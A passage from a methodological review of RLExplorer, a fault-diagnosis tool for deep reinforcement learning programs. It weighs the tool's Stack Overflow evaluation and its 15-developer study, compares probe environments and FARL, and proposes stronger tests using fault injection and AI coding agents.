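In discussing existing environment checkers, Gou and Lu remark that tests for range and NaN ("not a number", the usual marker of an invalid result) would pass a stale or rounded value. RLExplorer's checks for invalid values and for observations outside −10 to 10 are tests of this kind. Suppose the pole's angle was 0.05 at the last step and is 0.07 now. If the program returns 0.05 again, the wrong value passes both checks.

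Some of RLExplorer's other checks might help. A single stale observation creates two identical states in a row, which the repeated-states check could catch if it happened in the last 20% of episodes. A constant delay of one step would create no repeats. Zeroing every reward would make the reward spread flat, which the early stagnation check should flag. But none of the 24 checks tests for rounding. RLExplorer keeps no independent record of what the environment produced, so it can check only whether a value is plausible.

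### Small tasks with known answers

Developers can also locate a fault by temporarily replacing the task with probe environments, which are tiny tasks with known answers that each test a different part of the algorithm. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, part of the documentation for a software library, describes a set of them.

| Probe | What the agent should learn | Where to look if it fails |
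|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | The only observation has a value of 1 | The loss of the value network |
| Reward depends on the observation | The value of each observation | The learning of the value network |
| Discounted reward | The same, with later rewards discounted | The discounting |
| Reward depends on the action | The better action | The policy's loss or updates |
| Reward depends on both | The right action for each observation | The whole algorithm, batching or settings |

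AgileRL's *Probe Environments* include the correct answers in their code. The simplest environment, for example, stores a Q-value of 1.0 for the agent to match. The example script trains DQN for 3,000 learning steps on the discounting probe and 1,000 on each of the others, so running the whole set takes little compute. If an agent passes the first two probes but fails the third, which tests discounting, the developer knows to check the discount factor. One of the faults that RLExplorer missed was a wrongly computed discounted reward, which this probe might well have exposed.

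Probes can miss faults too. With only two actions, one bad reward may be enough to make the agent prefer the other action, so a program without epsilon-greedy exploration could pass. Probes also can't reveal a fault in the real environment.

AgileRL also has versions for language-model agents. In the simplest, the model earns a reward if its text contains a particular digit. A model that listed every digit would always earn the reward, so some of AgileRL's scripts measure accuracy by exact match.

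### Predicting the effect of a fix

*FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for causes. It designs a complete training setup for a task, including the observations, rewards, algorithm and settings. When an agent fails, the model examines the agent's training statistics and behaviour, proposes a cause and predicts what a specific change would improve. FARL can then test the prediction by making that change and keeping the rest of the setup fixed.

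In one case, a simulated hand could reach and lift an object but often failed to carry it to the target. The model suggested that simpler observations might help, so FARL removed seven of the 111 input features and kept the reward, algorithm, settings, training budget and seeds the same. The hand carried the object towards the target less often with the smaller set (38.44% of episodes) than with the full one (60.11%). FARL kept both versions and tried new training settings, which raised final success to 90.89% with the smaller set and 97.11% with the full one.

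The failed prediction is weaker evidence than it looks, because each percentage averages only three training runs. In the previous round, the standard deviation of success rates across seeds was about 51 percentage points. The result doesn't support the simpler observations, but it doesn't establish that they were worse.

FARL also uses far too much computation to be practical for fixing a CartPole program. Its search for the hand task took 408 million training steps, and it needs a fixed evaluator that scores the task separately from the training reward. Because it searches for a setup that works, it may replace a faulty component without identifying the fault. RLExplorer leaves the developer's program in place and is designed to diagnose what is wrong with it.

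A developer can still predict what each rerun will show before starting it. If a high learning rate is causing the entropy to fluctuate, halving the rate should also reduce the KL divergence between updates. If the cause is a missing replay buffer, adding one should steady the entropy without changing the learning rate.

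## Judging the tool by its two tests, on Stack Overflow programs and with 15 developers

Bouchoucha and colleagues tested RLExplorer by running it on faulty programs posted on Stack Overflow and by watching 15 DRL developers debug a program, first by hand and then with the tool.

### From 426 posts to 12 faults

The team collected Stack Overflow questions tagged "reinforcement learning" that included code and had an accepted answer. After removing duplicates and questions about installation, they had 426. Two team members read these and discarded the ones with incomplete code, crashes or problems they couldn't reproduce, which left 11 programs with 12 faults between them.

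For each program, they identified the fault from the accepted answer and wrote at least one diagnosis that RLExplorer should give. They counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the accepted answer. RLExplorer got 10 of the 12 right, or 83%.

| Fault | Algorithm and task | Time without the tool | Added time | Diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target network updated too rarely | DQN, CartPole | 135 s | 3.3% | Yes |
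| Target network updated too rarely | DQN, CartPole | 2,666 s | 14.2% | Yes |
| Missing exploration | DQN, CartPole | 711 s | 19.8% | Yes |
| Epsilon updated wrongly | DQN, CartPole | 3 s | 17.5% | Yes |
| Discounted reward computed wrongly | REINFORCE, CartPole | 170 s | 18.2% | No |
| Suboptimal exploration | DQN, MountainCar | 34,981 s | 11.4% | Yes |
| Missing terminal state | DQN, CartPole | 3,215 s | 12.0% | Yes |
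| End of episode not stored in the replay buffer | DQN and double DQN, CartPole | 27 s | 22.7% | Yes |
| Discount factor of 1 | DQN, CartPole | 60 s | 12.0% | Yes |
| Missing replay buffer | DQN, CartPole | 11 s | 22.3% | Yes |
| Epsilon decays too quickly | DQN, Pong | 67 s | 24.7% | Yes |
| Missing activation function | Same Pong program | – | – | No |

With only 12 faults, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 55% to 95%. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because it treats the faults as independent. Nine of the 11 programs use CartPole and ten use DQN. In July 2019, a user called Alex posted both of the programs that rarely update their target network, so they may be versions of the same code. The team also knew at least one program well beforehand, the stuck CartPole agent from Nikanjam and colleagues' taxonomy.

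The team gave reasons for both misses. There are many valid formulas for the discounted reward, so RLExplorer doesn't check how a program computes it. It did warn that the REINFORCE agent's uncertainty wasn't falling and that its rewards were still far from the maximum near the end. The developer would have known something was wrong, but not what. In the Pong program, the developer had left out the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, after two of the network's layers. The team left this kind of mistake to static tools that already look for it. That's sensible, but a developer has to run a static tool as well.

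The REINFORCE miss matters more than one fault in 12 suggests, because REINFORCE was the only on-policy algorithm in the test. On-policy algorithms learn only from actions chosen by the current policy, while off-policy ones such as DQN can also learn from older experience. Bouchoucha and colleagues state that RLExplorer supports both types. The test shows that the tool can run alongside an on-policy program and detect a problem, but it includes no example of the tool finding the cause.

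### What counted as correct

The rule for a correct diagnosis is less strict than it sounds. None of the 24 reinforcement learning checks tests for a missing replay buffer, yet the team credited RLExplorer with diagnosing one. They presumably accepted a warning about noisy learning as close enough. But for the REINFORCE program, they didn't accept warnings about uncertainty and low rewards. The paper doesn't list the warnings for each program, so it's hard to tell how closely a warning had to match the fault to count.

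The team also knew what each fault was before running the tool, which may have helped them choose the settings. For instance, the target network check uses an update period that the user supplies, so a developer who enters the faulty program's overly long period would get no warning from that check. The paper doesn't report which settings the team used or whether they kept the defaults.

Stack Overflow answers are also an unreliable ground truth. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues examined five collections of deep learning faults, many of them from Stack Overflow. Of the 305 faults they could assess, only 47 (15.4%) met all their conditions for realism: the faulty code, the fix and the training data had to match the original report, and the data had to be realistic. They tried to reproduce 90 faults, after relaxing the data conditions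 for one type, and succeeded with 49.

They didn't assess RLExplorer's programs. Those programs probably do better on data, because CartPole, MountainCar and Pong are standard environments that generate the data themselves. Matching the original code is more of a problem, because Bouchoucha and colleagues moved some programs from TensorFlow to PyTorch and replaced obsolete packages, which they acknowledge may have changed the logic. Two of them independently checked each adapted program.

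### Why there is no false alarm rate

RLExplorer sometimes warned about problems that the accepted answer didn't mention. These warnings could be false alarms or real faults that nobody on Stack Overflow noticed. The team couldn't tell which from the posts, so they checked the extra warnings by hand and concluded that these warnings were generally related to the main fault, as with the stuck CartPole agent.

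That conclusion is plausible, but it can't replace a false alarm rate, because a warning that fits the known fault might also appear on a healthy program. All 11 programs were faulty, so a tool that printed every possible warning for every program would have scored at least as well on this test.

Each accepted answer describes a fix, so a good control would have been to apply it, run RLExplorer again and see which warnings disappeared. The team reports no such runs. Any warning that remained would have meant either a second fault or a false alarm, and testing a few more healthy programs would have helped to tell which.

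### The cost in running time

RLExplorer increased running time by 16.2% on average, ranging from 3.3% to 24.7% across programs. Each figure is an average over five runs. The three programs with the highest percentages finish in about a minute or less, and the tool delayed them by at most 16 seconds. The MountainCar agent, which has to rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill, took almost ten hours to train, and the tool added 66 minutes. The total running time of the 11 programs rose by about 12%.

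Bouchoucha and colleagues expect more overhead for large agents or environments, because the tool records weights, activations and observations. Overhead was indeed highest on Pong, whose network has convolutional layers for processing images. They didn't test anything much larger. For a CartPole-sized program, the overhead hardly matters compared with an afternoon of debugging, and the developer can detach the tool once the program works.

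### Five planted faults and 15 developers

The team recruited the developers through their own contacts, who passed the invitation on. Twelve were men and three were women, all aged 18 to 30. Their experience with DRL ranged from under a year to five years, with a median of two. The paper usually calls them "experts", which overstates the experience of some.

Each developer had a one-hour video session with two of the authors. The program was a version of the DQN tutorial for CartPole by Paszke and Towers, into which the team had put five faults:

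- badly chosen starting weights in both networks
- badly chosen starting biases in both networks
- the target network choosing the actions instead of the main network
- a target network that is never refreshed
- an epsilon that decays very fast

The team rated the first two faults as low in severity and the other three as high. To save time and make the task fair, they marked where each fault was in the code, and the developers had to explain what was wrong there. The developers could search the web, but the authors in the session couldn't help them debug.

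After an introduction to RLExplorer and the program, each developer had 15 minutes to debug by hand, then 10 minutes with the tool. For the second period, the team counted only newly found faults.

| | By hand | With RLExplorer | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of faults diagnosed | 0.87 | 3.13 | 0.002 | 0.91 |
| Mean time to diagnose a fault | 427 s | 216 s | 0.03 | 0.18 |

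The effect size, called Vargha–Delaney Â₁₂, is the probability that a randomly chosen result with the tool is higher than one by hand, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. So developers usually found more faults and took less time with the tool.

Six of the 15 developers found no faults by hand, and none found all five. With the tool, every developer found at least one, and seven had found all five by the end.

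### How much of the "3.6 times" is due to the tool?

The 15 developers found 13 of a possible 75 faults by hand, then 47 of the remaining 62 with RLExplorer. That is an average of 0.87 faults per developer by hand and 3.13 with the tool, and the headline figure is the ratio of the two, about 3.6.

The developers always used the tool second, after each had spent 15 minutes reading the program and perhaps ruling out some ideas. No group continued by hand for another ten minutes, so nobody knows how many more faults the developers would have found without the tool.

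The developers found faults 5.4 times as fast in the second period as in the first. To explain the whole difference, practice would have had to make them more than five times as fast, which seems unlikely. If they had carried on by hand and practice had doubled their speed, they would have found about 17 more faults. The 47 they found with RLExplorer is 2.7 times that number. The tool probably helped a lot, but the study can't show whether it helped by a factor of 3.6 or 2.

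Counting only new faults puts the tool at a disadvantage, because a developer who had already found two could add at most three. But it also means that the two numbers cover different faults, since only those the developer hadn't managed to diagnose by hand were left for the second period.

Part of the drop from 427 to 216 seconds may also come from the shorter time limit. If the team measured each time from the start of a period, faults found at random moments would take 450 seconds on average in the 15-minute period and 300 seconds in the 10-minute one. The six developers who found nothing by hand have no manual time to compare, and the paper doesn't explain how the team dealt with them.

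The choice of faults is a bigger problem than the order. RLExplorer has a check for each of the five faults, so the study measures how much the tool helps with faults it was built to find. The combination of faults also made trial and error unusually hard. The program chose its actions with a target network that never changed, and until that was fixed, correcting the weights, the biases or epsilon couldn't make the agent learn, so a correct repair might have looked useless.

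To the team's credit, marking the faults made debugging by hand easier. But it also made false alarms harmless, because developers could ignore a warning about any unmarked part of the program. In real work, checking such a warning might take an hour.

Bouchoucha and colleagues anticipated some of these concerns. They gave all the developers the same introduction so that they started out equally familiar with the program. This makes the developers comparable, but each could still learn during the first 15 minutes. The team also shortened the period with the tool to offset any advantage from familiarity. This makes the result more convincing, but without a control group there is no way to know whether five minutes was the right amount. They took the faults from Stack Overflow, which shows that people make such mistakes, but not that these five are typical or a fair test of a tool that checks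 for all of them.

The study whose method they say they followed controlled for order better. Schoop, Huang and Hartmann (2021) tested Umlaut, a debugging tool for supervised networks, on 15 people, using two programs with three faults each. Everyone debugged one program with the tool and the other without it, for 15 minutes each, and the researchers varied both which program came first and whether the tool came first. This balanced design fits into an hour. Participants found an average of 2.8 faults with Umlaut and 1.8 without, a ratio of about 1.6. That isn't directly comparable with RLExplorer's ratio of 3.6, because participants could find at most three faults and the programs were simpler to debug by hand.

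One of Umlaut's users also raised a danger that the RLExplorer study could not have detected. This participant said that relying on Umlaut made them less likely to scrutinise parts of the program it hadn't flagged. That habit does no harm if the tool covers every fault in the program.

### What the developers thought of it

According to Bouchoucha and colleagues, all the developers were highly satisfied with RLExplorer overall, 92% found it easy to use, and 86% were strongly willing to use it in future. They rated the ease of adding it to a program 4.43 on average, on a scale of 1 to 5. However, the researchers recruited the developers through their own network, and two of the researchers watched them try the tool, which tends to make feedback more favorable.

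The developers also rated the relevance of the checks, giving them an average of 4.4. They rated the loss check highest, at 4.57, which surprised the team because a DRL agent can improve without its loss falling. They rated the check on biases lowest, at 4.0. These ratings reflect what developers think is worth checking rather than how accurate the checks are, since the developers rated descriptions of the checks and saw the tool run on only one program.

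Some of the survey data seem to be missing. If 15 people give whole-number ratings, the average can be 4.40 or 4.47, but not 4.43. With 14 answers, a total of 62 gives 4.43 and a total of 64 gives 4.57. A share of 92% is also impossible with 15 people, since 14 of 15 is 93%. One missing answer would hardly change the results, but the paper doesn't mention any. Both this paper and Schoop and colleagues' paper report 15 participants, 12 male and 3 female, aged 18 to 30. That match may well be a coincidence, but publishing the individual answers would settle both questions.

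### What a stronger test would need

The most important addition is healthy programs. If RLExplorer reported no faults in 60 fault-free runs, we could be 95% confident that its false alarm rate on similar runs is below 5%. Testing more faults would also help, since 83 correct diagnoses out of 100 would narrow the confidence interval to between 74% and 89%.

Fault-injection tools could supply both. Thomas and colleagues used their taxonomy to derive 15 ways of injecting a fault, and built eight of them into μPRL. They train pairs of agents on the same random seeds, one with the fault and one without, and test whether the faulty agent fails significantly more often. They discard faults that do no detectable harm and those so severe that the faulty agent fails in over 90% of the cases where the fault-free one succeeds.

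RLExplorer could monitor both agents in each pair. A warning that appears only for the faulty agent would count as a success, and the same warning for the healthy agent would count as a false alarm. Thomas and colleagues used four algorithms, including the on-policy PPO, and four tasks ranging from CartPole to a simulated humanoid, so using their set-up would also fill the biggest gaps in the Stack Overflow test. The 83% figure might drop, because some of μPRL's faults, such as training for too few episodes or starting to learn at the wrong time, have no matching check in RLExplorer.

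RLMutation may suit developers who write their own algorithms better than μPRL does. According to Thomas and colleagues, this earlier tool also injects mistakes into the algorithm itself, such as omitting the terminal state or choosing the wrong loss function. DRLMutation is another possible source of injected faults.

*Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) provides a newer collection of thousands of faulty runs from seven environments, including CartPole and Pong. The runs come from agents that had finished training, with some of their actions replaced by others. RLExplorer monitors training, so it would have nothing to diagnose in these runs.

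Whoever runs the test should fix the settings and decide what counts as a correct diagnosis in advance. Gou and Lu wrote a protocol before each of their registered experiments and recorded any later changes in dated amendments. Doing the same for RLExplorer would remove the suspicion that knowing the answer influenced the settings or the scoring. Ideally, people outside the team would choose the faults.

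A new study with developers should use two programs in varying order, as Schoop and colleagues did, and leave the faults unmarked. The programs should include some faults that RLExplorer doesn't cover, and the developers should try to repair the faults they find.

It would also need a more current comparison than debugging by hand, because AI agents can now diagnose and repair training runs. In *AutoRL* (2026), agents monitored the training of a language model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, for about 115 hours and revised the set-up as needed. The model's accuracy on reasoning problems improved, while a run with the original set-up deteriorated. Four of the repairs corrected errors in the program that graded the model's answers, which RLExplorer couldn't have found. There was only one run of each kind, so the result doesn't establish how reliable such agents are. But a developer choosing a debugging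 method today would want to know whether RLExplorer adds anything to what an AI agent can find from the code and the logs.

AI agents could also take the place of the participants. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, outline a benchmark in which a coding agent uses different explanation methods to diagnose a malfunctioning DRL agent and then repairs it. They have so far published only the plan. Researchers could test RLExplorer in the same way, by giving a coding agent the faulty program with or without the tool's warnings and comparing how often it repairs the fault. The agent could start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, which would prevent a practice effect, and a hundred attempts would be easier to arrange than a hundred developers. The results might not carry over to people, who may need the explanations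 in the warnings more than an AI agent does.

### Use by others

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of either test or a comparison of RLExplorer with another tool. There is also no published account of a project outside the team using it to find a fault, and the public tutorial was written by a team member. People may have used RLExplorer without reporting it, so the lack of published accounts is weak evidence of how many have tried it, but every performance figure comes from the people who built it. The Stack Overflow test would be an easy one to repeat first, because the 11 programs ran for less than 12 hours in total and the team has published a replication package.
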